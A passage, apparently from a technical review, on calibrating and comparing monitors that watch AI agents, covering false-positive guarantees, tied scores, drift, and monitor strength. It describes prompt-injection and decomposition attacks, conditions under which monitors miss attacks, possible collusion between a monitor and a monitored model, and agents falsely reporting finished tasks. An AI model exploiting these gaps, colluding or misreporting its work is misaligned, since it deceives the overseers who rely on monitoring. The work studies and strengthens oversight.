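The right-hand side is the chance of seeing m flags or fewer in n benign outputs if the true FPR were exactly α. The developer picks the largest m that keeps this chance below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. Setting m to zero gives the smallest usable sample, log δ / log(1 − α). For 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 benign outputs at a 5% FPR limit, 149 at 2%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%.

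The guarantee lowers the catch rate. The next table shows the rule applied to a monitor with d′ = 2, which would catch 37% of attacks if its true FPR were exactly 1%. The last two columns give medians over repeated samples.

| Benign outputs in the sample | Flags the rule allows | True FPR | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.47% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.69% | 32% |
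| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |

With 299 benign outputs, the monitor misses nearly half of the attacks it could have caught. With 10,000, the guarantee lowers the catch rate by about two percentage points. Benign outputs are usually easy to collect, so using a larger sample is the obvious way to recover most of the lost catch rate.

A weaker guarantee lets a monitor catch many more attacks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a threshold that keeps the FPR under the limit with high probability to one that keeps it under the limit on average over many calibration samples. The average version requires (m + 1)/(n + 1) to be no more than the limit, where m is the number of flags among n benign outputs. At a 1% limit and 299 benign outputs, it allows two flags where the stricter version allows none, and the d′ = 2 monitor typically catches about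 36% of attacks. But the true FPR exceeds 1% in 42% of calibration samples. In the paper's tests on language models' solutions to maths problems, the average version also caught more of the wrong solutions than the stricter one.

The average version of the guarantee seems good enough when people read the flags. If the threshold is too low, the queue grows and the developer can raise the threshold within days. The stricter guarantee is more useful when a flag automatically stops an agent, or when the developer has only a small test set and no live traffic to correct the estimate.

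Both guarantees hold only if the calibration outputs are independent and come from the same source as later traffic. Three hundred steps from six agent runs are not independent, because steps in the same run resemble each other, so the effective sample size may be closer to six than to 300. Tong and colleagues also keep the classifier's training data separate from the benign data used to set the threshold. For a prompted monitor, the equivalent is to calibrate on outputs the developer did not read while improving the prompt.

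The catch rate also has sampling error. If a monitor catches 120 of 200 test attacks, the 95% interval runs from 53% to 67%, even when the threshold is exactly right. Tong and colleagues plot both uncertainties as a band showing the range of plausible catch rates for each guaranteed limit on the FPR. On a medical data set of 498 tumour samples, the bands of two classifiers overlapped at every limit, so the data could not show which was better.

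### When many outputs share a score

A developer cannot always set a threshold that flags 1% of benign outputs. Language models asked for a score from 1 to 10 use only a few values, and a threshold cannot separate outputs with equal scores. If 3% of benign outputs score 10, a threshold of 10 flags that 3%, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

A monitor's saturation floor is the lowest non-zero FPR it can reach, which equals the share of benign outputs that tie at the top score. In an extreme case from Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the floor was 63%. The monitor read the whole conversation and rated the intent behind it, and the attacks were instructions that an outsider had planted in a tool's output. The benign runs also contained planted instructions, but the agent ignored them. The monitor still gave that share of them the top score because the malicious text was there whether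 or not the agent followed it.

A finer scale would not have fixed this monitor, because its AUC was only 0.52. When Pramod and colleagues instead asked the same model to rate the agent's latest action, it caught nearly all the attacks at a 10% FPR. The 63% figure also depends on the test set. If only one benign run in 100 contained a planted instruction, and no other benign run reached the top score, the FPR floor would be about 0.6%.

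Less extreme floors on the false-positive rate (FPR) often leave monitors with no usable threshold at strict limits. Pramod and colleagues tested three main monitor prompts on two types of attack, using Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. Five of the six combinations had no usable threshold at an FPR of 2%. They chose their loose limit of 10% partly because most monitors could meet it.

Ties lower on the scale also cause problems. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a monitor, gave each message a single whole-number score. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of benign runs, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. To keep false positives within 10%, the developer would have had to use 10, which caught 55% of the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single whole-number scores but caught over 96% within the same limit. Whole-number scores are therefore a problem only when many benign outputs share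 a score and flagging them all would exceed the limit.

A model asked for a score from 0 to 100 may use only a fraction of the available values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 rated answers on that scale and used only about 20 different numbers. Two answers to the same question tied 67% of the time.

Averaging several samples allows more possible scores. The mean of five scores from 1 to 10 can take 46 values, in steps of 0.2, instead of 10. However, outputs that score 10 in every sample still tie at 10. The Gemma monitors that had no usable threshold at 2% were already averaging five samples, so averaging alone is not always enough.

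Token probabilities give a finer score without extra samples. Before a model writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and some providers make these probabilities available. The developer can use the expected score instead of the number the model writes:

expected score = Σ (probability of score y) × y

Suppose a monitor assigns 60% probability to a score of 10 and 40% to 9 for one output, and 90% to 10 and 10% to 9 for another. The most likely score is 10 for both, but the expected scores are 9.6 and 9.9. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that the expected score can separate outputs that have the same most likely score, but not that the output with the higher expected score is more suspicious. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scored companies' climate disclosures, offers some evidence that the extra detail is useful. Its weighted scores separated companies on a list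 of top performers from the others better than the written scores did.

This method probably helps less when the monitor reasons at length before giving a score, because the reasoning often determines the score and leaves nearly all the probability on one number.

The monitor can also compare tied outputs directly. In the GPT-5 experiment, asking which of two answers was better almost always produced a preference and recovered information missing from the tied scores. For an audit, the monitor would need to compare only the outputs that tie at the threshold, which limits the number of comparisons.

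The simplest remedy is to break ties at random. If 3% of benign outputs score 10 and the budget allows 1%, reviewers read a random third of the outputs that score 10. This stays within the budget but catches only a third of the attacks that score 10. If 63% of benign outputs got the top score, reviewers with the same budget would read one in 63 of the top-scoring outputs, and the catch rate could not exceed 1.6%.

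Random tie-breaking can change which outputs an audit covers even when it barely changes the full ranking, because an audit uses only the top. If 300 of 10,000 outputs tie for first place and reviewers read 100 of them, two random draws will share only about 33 outputs, although the two full rankings have a correlation above 0.999. Reports that random tie-breaking makes little difference usually concern whole rankings. *Street-Level AI* (2025), for example, ranked households by score ten times, breaking ties at random each time, and found a correlation above 0.98 between any two rankings.

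Counting the distinct scores a monitor produces is a useful check before calibration. Pramod and colleagues found that one model's default settings made it write such long reasoning that it ran out of space before giving a score. The software recorded the lowest score whenever this happened, and the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.50. The number of distinct scores also fell, from 303 to 10, so a developer could have found the fault without any labelled attacks.

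### One per cent of steps or one per cent of runs

A small FPR per step adds up quickly over a long run. If a benign run has 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

To flag only 1% of such runs, the monitor would need an FPR per step of

1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.02%

If the false alarms all fall in the same few runs instead, the share of flagged runs can be as low as 1%. A developer can't calculate the per-run rate from the per-step rate without knowing how strongly false alarms cluster.

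The simplest solution is to calibrate on runs. The developer takes the highest score in each benign run and sets the threshold so that 1% of these maximum scores reach it. Schirmer and colleagues likewise define a false alarm as a flag at any step of a safe sequence, and they choose one threshold for all steps. The method works no matter how the steps within a run depend on each other, as long as the runs are independent. It also needs no more data than calibrating on steps. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 0.02% per step takes about 15,000 independent steps, or nearly 300 runs of 50 steps, and guaranteeing 1% per run takes 299 runs.

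Whether to control the false-positive rate per step or per run depends on how much a reviewer has to read after a flag. The rate per step determines the workload if the reviewer looks only at the flagged step, and the rate per run determines it if the reviewer has to open the whole run to understand that step. The rate per run can be very high even for a monitor that scores well on another measure. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested four earlier monitors and counted a run as flagged if any step raised an alarm. One of the four had a high F1 score on one kind of unsafe run but flagged nearly all benign runs.

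With a single threshold, long runs are also more likely than short ones to raise a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.02% per step, a 5-step run has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 500-step run has nearly 10%, so most false alarms come from the longest runs. Schirmer and colleagues note that scores may also rise or fall systematically over a sequence, and suggest separate thresholds for different steps as future work.

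### When benign traffic changes

Even a threshold based on 100,000 outputs gives the intended FPR only on similar traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how far off a threshold can be on other traffic. They studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Most of the detectors read the model's internal activations. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, and then applied them to harmless prompts from real users.

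One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on which of four language models it was protecting. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. With a sample of 200, chance alone would rarely have pushed the rate above about 9%. When the researchers calibrated the first detector on samples of real prompts of the same size, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the type of prompt was the main cause.

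Calibrating on real prompts lowered the first detector's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama 2 it also cut the average catch rate over twelve kinds of attack from 97% to 57%. The earlier Dolly threshold had reached 97% only by flagging nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. At a 1% target, thresholds from real prompts gave measured FPRs of 0.4% to 2.0% across all the detectors. Each of those rates comes from only 2 to 10 flags in 500 prompts, so sampling error could explain most of the spread.

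A small error in the threshold can have a large effect on the catch rate. One family of attacks in the study used a fixed template, and the detector gave them all nearly the same score. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Those two rates differ by only 11 false positives among the 500 benign test prompts. A catch rate measured where the ROC curve is this steep could easily be very different on another sample.

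The threshold a monitor needs can change with the mix of tasks, even when the monitor still works. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. In systems where a small model drafts text for a larger model to accept or reject, it flags queries with an unusually low acceptance rate. Normal acceptance rates differed between chat, maths, programming and news summarisation, so a threshold from one area could be badly wrong in another. The detector still separated triggered queries from clean ones in all four areas, with an AUC of 0.874 in the hardest.

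Replacing the monitored model can have the same effect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to develop alarm rules for dialogues that drift off course, then applied the rules unchanged to two other models. On the first model, one rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 drifting dialogues and 6 of 12 stable ones. On the second, it did so in 16 of 18 drifting dialogues and 3 of 12 stable ones. These samples are tiny, but false-alarm rates of 50% and 25% are far too high for an audit.

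*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other causes of drift, including new users, changes to the documents a system retrieves, and people who try to misuse it. Longer tasks can also cause drift. If an agent's typical run grows from 50 steps to 100, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign runs will flag up to about 2%, even if every step looks the same as before.

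The developer of a busy service can detect most of this drift by counting flags. At 100,000 outputs a day and an FPR of 1%, the developer expects about 1,000 false alarms a day, give or take about 30 if outputs are independent. If the FPR rises to 1.2%, the 200 extra flags are obvious within a day. Real traffic is clustered, so the count varies more than this, but a lasting change would still stand out. At 1,000 outputs a day, the developer expects only 10 false alarms and would need several weeks to notice the same rise.

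The developer needs the reviewers' verdicts, not just flag counts, to tell whether the extra flags are attacks or harmless work. When labelling is expensive, the developer can use a method like the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which supplements a small number of human labels with labels from another model. In a test on question answering, the method's own false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

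Instead of fixing a threshold, developers can also send reviewers the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs each day. The workload then stays constant, but drift changes the catch rate. If a new project produces many harmless but odd-looking outputs that score highly, reviewers will miss attacks they would have read a month earlier, and the flag count will still be 1,000. To detect this, the developer would have to score a set of known attacks regularly and check how many still rank in the top 1,000.

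### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Published catch rates often come from thresholds that researchers chose on the same benign outputs they used to measure the FPR. Pramod and colleagues did this for their main results and then measured the effect. They randomly split the benign runs 500 times, each time setting the threshold on a tenth of the runs and testing it on the rest. The average catch rate hardly changed, but on one of the two types of attack, the share of attacks that the monitor first flagged at the right time, neither early nor late, fell by about 12 percentage points. For the main results, they had picked whichever threshold gave the best timing, which isn't possible when the threshold is set in advance.

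The averages hide large errors in individual cases. One split left 58 benign runs for calibration, with a target FPR of 10%. The resulting thresholds had true FPRs between 1.3% and 13.0% for the reported monitors. The monitor at 1.3% caught 54% of the attacks, compared with 86% when the researchers chose its threshold on the test data. Tied scores probably contributed to that error, along with the small sample.

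The bias in the average should be larger at 1%, where fewer benign outputs determine the threshold. If a researcher has 300 benign outputs and picks the lowest threshold that flags only three, the threshold sits just above the fourth-highest score. Its true FPR is 4/301 on average, or 1.33%, so a monitor with d′ = 2 would appear to catch about 40% of attacks at a 1% FPR instead of 37%. With 3,000 benign outputs, the average true FPR is 1.03% and the bias nearly disappears.

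Settings other than the threshold can also fit the test data by luck or by choice. The jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues studied most closely comes with a random seed for each language model. The seed determines the reference prompts that the detector compares new prompts with, the sample of test attacks, and the random parts of the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the detector with 50 seeds per model. The released seed had the highest average AUC for three of the four models and the second highest for the other. On Mistral, at a nominal 5% FPR, the detector caught 100% of template attacks with the released seed and 30% with the median seed. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the detector's developers chose the seeds.

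## What happens when the monitor is made stronger

Researchers can measure what a stronger monitor adds by keeping the outputs fixed and changing only the monitor. *StepShield* compared two models whose prices differed fiftyfold and found no clear difference, though its attacks may have been too easy to reveal one. In a larger test of this kind, Pramod and colleagues compared ten language models. Bigger monitors generally caught more, but the gain depended on the kind of attack and on what the monitor was asked to judge.

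### The same transcripts with larger monitors

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with a user and a set of tools, and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection attack, the agent obeys an instruction an outsider planted.

The starting material came from two earlier benchmarks, and Google's Gemma 4 26B wrote the rest of each transcript, including the tool outputs. The set has 582 harmful decomposition transcripts, 583 benign ones, and another 582 harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in. In another 1,881 transcripts, the agent obeys an injected instruction, and in 947 it ignores one. In the remaining 1,644, the agent refuses partway through a harmful task.

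Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompts for general-purpose language models, and three used guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They ran three of the prompts on nearly all ten models:

- The latest-message monitor reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- The action monitor reads the whole conversation and rates the agent's latest action.
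- The intent monitor reads the whole conversation and rates the intent behind the tasks so far.

The best evidence on monitor size comes from four of Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models, which have between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives their catch rates at an FPR of at most 10%.

| Parameters | Decomposition, latest-message monitor | Decomposition, action monitor | Injection, latest-message monitor | Injection, action monitor |
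|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 69% | 78% | 59% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 73% | 90% | 60% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 70% | 93% | 62% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 84% | 95% | 75% | over 99% |

The action monitor improved the most. Its catch rate more than doubled on injection attacks, and its miss rate on decomposition attacks fell from 22% to 5%. The latest-message monitor hardly improved between 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

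A false-positive rate of 10% is five to ten times what an audit budget of 1 or 2% allows. The normal model gives a rough estimate of catch rates at a stricter limit. For the action monitor on injection attacks, its predictions at 10% are within about four percentage points of the measured catch rates, so it may be a fair guide at 1%.

| Parameters | AUC | Measured catch rate at 10% FPR | Predicted at 10% FPR | Predicted at 1% FPR |
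|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.81 | 46% | 49% | 14% |
| 4 billion | 0.92 | 73% | 76% | 36% |
| 9 billion | 0.96 | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| 27 billion | 0.98 | over 99% | 96% | 76% |

On these estimates, going from the smallest model to the largest doubles the catch rate at 10% FPR and multiplies it by five at 1%. A comparison at a loose FPR limit may therefore understate how much a stronger monitor helps at a strict one. But the last column is extrapolated, and on decomposition attacks the same method predicts catch rates at 10% FPR that are 7 to 9 points too low. The method also doesn't account for the saturation floor, which can make strict limits impossible to meet.

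Parameter count is a poor guide to how well monitors from different model families perform. With the action prompt, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, caught 79% of injection attacks, fewer than the Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, caught 35% of decomposition attacks as a latest-message monitor, half as many as the smallest Qwen model, although its AUC was slightly higher (0.88 against 0.86). Tied scores probably explain Mistral's low catch rate, because they would have forced it to use a threshold far stricter than the false-positive limit required.

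Gemma both wrote the transcripts and served as a monitor, but the results give no sign that it was lenient towards its own work. With the action prompt, it caught almost the same share of each kind of attack as the largest Qwen3.5 model. Because every attack came from one mid-sized model, these results show only what a larger monitor gains when the attacks stay equally difficult.

### What the monitor reads and what it rates

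A smaller monitor can catch more attacks than a larger one if it reads more of the conversation. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 90% of decomposition attacks when it read the whole conversation, while the 27-billion-parameter model caught 84% when it read only the latest message. Both rated the agent's latest action.

The extra context helps only if the monitor can use it. On injection attacks, reading the whole conversation raised the largest model's catch rate from 75% to over 99% but lowered the smallest model's from 59% to 46%. Every model larger than the smallest did better with the whole conversation, so a developer who tested the two prompts only on the smallest model would have picked the wrong one for the others.

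Making the model larger did not help when the monitor was prompted to look for the wrong thing. On injection attacks, the intent monitor's AUC was 0.71 with the smallest Qwen model and about 0.6 with the other three. The smallest model caught 26% of attacks at 10% FPR, the next smallest caught 18%, and the two largest had no usable threshold that kept FPR within 10%. The benign transcripts also contain planted instructions, which a larger model probably recognises more reliably whether or not the agent obeys them.

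Pramod and colleagues also used four prompts to test whether reasoning step by step before giving a score made monitors better at catching decomposition attacks. With Gemma, the monitors wrote 49 to 80 times as much text and their AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04. With Qwen3.6 27B, they wrote 38 to 113 times as much and the AUC fell slightly for all four prompts. These monitors already had AUCs of 0.84 or more, so they had limited room to improve, and longer reasoning might help more on harder attacks.

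The guard models did well only on decomposition attacks. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, caught 90% of these when given the benchmark's own list of forbidden behaviour, but 52% of injection attacks. Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, caught 69% and 24% respectively. The general-purpose Qwen model with 9 billion parameters caught 93% and 88% as an action monitor. Pramod and colleagues note that the guard models had no category for an agent that obeys an injected instruction.

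### Refusals that still raise the alarm

In some of the most suspicious-looking benign transcripts in the benchmark, the agent refuses to continue. Pramod and colleagues made these by cutting off harmful decomposition transcripts at a chosen point and having Gemma write a refusal there. If the agent refuses at what would have been its first harmful step, it has done nothing harmful, so they count any flag as a false positive.

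With thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate on ordinary benign transcripts, the monitors that rate actions flagged 28–48% of these refusals on most models. The intent monitor flagged 82–99% on nine of the ten models, and on most models it scored the refusal message itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. A refusal usually explains why the agent is stopping, for example because the requests look like fraud, and the intent monitor treats that explanation as evidence of bad intent.

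Larger monitors did not stop flagging refusals. As the Qwen models grew from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the latest-message monitor went from flagging 15% of refusals to flagging 29%. The action monitor went from 36% to 40%, with a dip in between.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the developer wants to find. A developer looking for users with bad intentions would want to see both the refused and the harmful versions of a transcript, but one looking for misbehaving agents would be paying people to read transcripts of well-behaved ones. The action monitor flagged preparation that came before the refusal, such as drafting a misleading email, and almost never flagged the refusal itself. The harmful versions contain the same preparation, and a flag there counts as a catch. With Gemma as the monitor, 47% of the refused transcripts had a flag before the first harmful step,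 so about half of its 95% catch rate on the harmful versions comes from flags raised before the agent had done anything harmful.

Refusals are benign runs that the monitor has trouble telling apart from attacks, and a few could use up a strict false-positive budget. If 2% of benign runs ended in refusal and the monitor flagged 40% of those, the false-positive rate from refusals alone would be 0.8%, most of a 1% budget. A stricter threshold would flag fewer refusals, but also fewer ordinary runs.

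### Comparing monitors that answer yes or no

Many evaluations ask the monitor only whether an output is bad. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models this way, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Their benchmark has 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs, each with one bad and one benign response to the same kind of task. There are three categories:

- Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code.
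- Sycophancy and bias covers cases where a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one.
- Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task, or the test that marks it, while defeating its purpose.

Yang and colleagues report miss rates (100% minus the catch rate) ranging from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false alarm rate (the FPR).

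Whether a monitor flags an output depends on how well it can tell bad outputs from benign ones and how suspicious an output must look before it flags it. Suppose two monitors are equally good at telling them apart, with a d′ of 1.4, but one flags outputs more readily. That monitor has an FPR of 36% and misses 15% of attacks, while the other has an FPR of 5% and misses 60%. The first looks far better if we compare only miss rates, but both would catch the same share of attacks at the same FPR.

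The negative correlation between misses and false alarms suggests that much of the difference between the 22 models comes from how readily they flag something. If they had differed only in how well they discriminate, the better ones would have had fewer of both, and the correlation would have been positive.

The fairest comparison uses graded scores and reads off each monitor's catch rate at the same FPR. A developer who wants to keep a yes-or-no prompt can often use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the score. When a study publishes only the two rates, the equal-variance normal model gives an estimate of the monitor's discriminability:

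d′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Yang and colleagues give detection and false-positive rates for four models under several prompts. One prompt asked the monitor for only a verdict, and another also required it to quote evidence. The table shows two of the models, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Prompt | Catch rate | FPR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict only | 85% | 36% | 1.4 |
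| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict with evidence | 93% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 70% | 39% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict with evidence | 80% | 36% | 1.2 |

Asking for evidence halved the miss rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also made the model flag most benign responses, and its d′ (a measure of discrimination) fell slightly. Qwen3-14B missed less and raised fewer false alarms, so it did discriminate better. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly trades misses against false alarms, which fits the Gemini result but not the Qwen3-14B result.

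A single d′ can also hide large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. The next table gives d′ in each category for the verdict-only prompt.

| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 was far better than GPT-4o-mini at spotting safety violations but no better at the other two categories. No model led in all three. A developer who switched between these monitors might catch many more attacks of one kind but no more of the others.

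The false alarm rates may be somewhat overestimated. For harmful questions, the benign example is whichever of two replies human raters preferred, and a preferred reply can still be harmful. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may therefore be correct.

All these monitors would be hard to use with a strict audit budget. Gemini's lowest FPR with any prompt was 36%, which it reached with the verdict-only prompt. If reviewers could read only 1% of benign outputs, they would have to pick one in 36 of its flags at random, and would see about 2.4% of attacks. If the same model gave graded scores with a d′ of 1.4, they could read the highest-scoring outputs first and see about 18% of attacks.

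### When a small classifier beats a language model

A more capable model is not always better at telling good outputs from bad. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent says it has finished a job when it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it.

Advani used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checks the final state of the database. Agents failed in 1,730 of them. He labelled 616 of these failures as false successes because the agent's last message matched fixed text patterns for claiming success and none for admitting failure. When he checked 200 labels by hand, he agreed with 91.5% of them.

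Advani then compared two kinds of monitor. One was a small classifier that counted words and pairs of words in the conversation and combined the counts with decision trees. The other was a language model prompted to judge from the conversation whether the agent had completed the task, and to rate its confidence. He tried five of these judges with several prompts. The best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed from the conversation, had an AUC of only 0.64.

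When each monitor flagged the most suspicious 10% of its test conversations, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison overstates the gap because the two test sets had very different shares of false successes. The share follows from the published figures:

share of attacks = share flagged × precision / catch rate

The results imply that false successes make up about 7% of conversations for the classifier (10% × 50% / 72%) and about 45% for the judge (10% × 58% / 13%). At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of conversations can find at most 22% of the false successes. Converting each result to a false-positive rate removes most of this problem.

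| Share flagged | Classifier's FPR | Classifier's catch rate | Judge's FPR | Judge's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 51% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 72% | 8% | 13% |
| 20% | 15% | 89% | 16% | 25% |

The classifier still does much better than the judge. In the last row, where their FPRs are almost equal, the classifier catches more than three times as many false successes. The judge does only slightly better than flagging at random.

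With the standard split, the classifier was trained on about 430 labelled false successes and 5,700 real successes from the same benchmark. The judge saw no labelled examples and had to infer what a false success looks like from a general instruction. Advani found that judges tended to believe agents that sounded confident. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

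The classifier's advantage depended on how closely the test conversations resembled its training data. Its AUC was 0.94 when training and test conversations were split at random, 0.83 when the test tasks were new, and 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones or the reverse. The classifier's catch rates in the table probably come from the random split, because an AUC of 0.94 gives almost exactly those rates under the normal model. Under the same model, with the FPR held at 5.4%, the catch rate would fall from 72% to about 39% on new tasks and 16% in a new industry, which is close to what the judge's AUC would give.

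A second experiment used coding agents that operate simulated apps. The classifier had an AUC of 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but this result is a poor measure of the judge. The agents had failed in every run, and the two groups of runs differed only in whether the agent had reported success. The judges had to say whether the agent completed the task, so a perfect judge would have said no every time and could not have separated the groups.

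Advani also trained DeBERTa, a small language model with 184 million parameters, on the same labelled customer-service conversations, which allows a comparison with the training data held fixed. On new tasks, DeBERTa's AUC was 0.83, the same as the decision-tree classifier's, while a simpler word-count classifier reached 0.85. This shows that the word counts contained most of what DeBERTa could use. DeBERTa is tiny by current standards, though, so a large model might still gain from the same examples.

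The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool. In Advani's results, though, general ability was clearly a poor predictor of discrimination. A developer with labelled examples of a specific, recurring failure should probably try a small classifier before paying for a stronger judge. No such examples exist for attacks that nobody has seen before.

### OpenAI's strongest model as a monitor

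OpenAI uses its most capable models to monitor the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026, it reported that the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor read everything the agents saw and did, including their written reasoning, and covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

IT Brief UK reported that by then the system had been operating for five months and had read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations had triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation had reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

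OpenAI's alert rate is at most about one in 10,000 runs, or roughly seven alerts a day, so people could review every one. That is at least a hundred times stricter than a 1% audit budget and a thousand times stricter than the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues used. Their catch rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would do at OpenAI's alert rate.

The number of alerts doesn't show how many attacks the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as some they hadn't. This check is useful, but it covers only behaviour that people noticed without the monitor's help. That behaviour is less likely to include subtle attacks, which a monitor is most likely to miss.

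Using the strongest model as the monitor closes the capability gap but brings back the worry that a model might protect copies of itself. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion. He still favoured relying mainly on the strongest models, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI had seen came mostly from agents fixated on finishing a task or appearing to finish it. OpenAI also runs several monitors on each run, including older models.

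An older model is less likely to collude with a new one, and it may catch things the new one overlooks. How much it adds depends on how much its mistakes differ from the new model's. Its flags also take up reviewers' time. If two monitors each flag 1% of benign runs and never flag the same one, reviewers have to read 2% of benign runs, so under a fixed budget both monitors would need stricter thresholds.

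## What happens when the monitored model is made stronger

When a developer upgrades the monitored model but keeps the same monitor, the catch rate can fall for two reasons. The new model's attacks may get lower suspicion scores. Its legitimate work may also get higher or more variable scores, because the monitor can't follow all of it. Either change leaves fewer attacks scoring above the most suspicious-looking benign outputs.

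### Lower attack scores and higher benign scores

Suppose the monitor's scores for the old model's benign and attack outputs followed normal distributions of equal variance with a d′ of 3, so it caught 75% of attacks at 1% FPR. The table shows the effect of several changes, first at the old threshold and then at a new one that flags 1% of the new model's benign outputs. The unit is the standard deviation of the old model's scores.

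| Change with the new model | FPR at the old threshold | Catch rate at the old threshold | Catch rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Attack scores fall by 1 | 1% | 37% | 37% |
| Benign scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 37% |
| Benign standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 6.0% | 75% | 31% |
| Attack scores fall by 1 and benign standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 6.0% | 37% | 7% |
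| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |

If benign scores rise by 1, the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) drops as much as it would if attack scores fell by 1. A study that reuses the old threshold and tests only attacks will miss this drop, because the catch rate at that threshold stays at 75% while the FPR rises from 1% to 9%. Raising the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1% cuts the catch rate to 37%.

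A wider spread of benign scores is even easier to overlook, because comparing the two models' average benign scores would show no difference.

Reusing a threshold can also make the monitor look worse than it is. If the new model's work is more polished throughout, attacks and benign outputs may both score lower. The catch rate at the old threshold then halves, but the monitor still separates the two as well as before, and a new threshold brings the catch rate back to 75%.

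A developer can measure the two effects separately by collecting attacks and benign outputs from both models and scoring them all with the same monitor. Testing the new model's attacks against a threshold set on the old model's benign outputs shows how much the change in attacks lowers the catch rate. Testing the old model's attacks against a threshold set on the new model's benign outputs shows how much the change in legitimate work lowers it. If attack scores fell by 1 and the benign standard deviation rose to 1.5, these tests would give catch rates of 37% and 31%, but the catch rate with both changes together would be only 7%.

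### Wrong answers from stronger models

Studies of answer checking systematically vary both the model that solves a problem and the model that checks the solution. The checking model, called the verifier, judges whether the solution is correct without seeing the answer key. If we treat a wrong solution as an attack and a rejection as a flag, the verifier's catch rate is the share of wrong solutions it rejects, and its FPR is the share of correct solutions it rejects.

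*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested every pairing of 15 models as solver and verifier. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about written passages. Each solver wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the verifiers judged eight of them, four correct and four wrong where possible.

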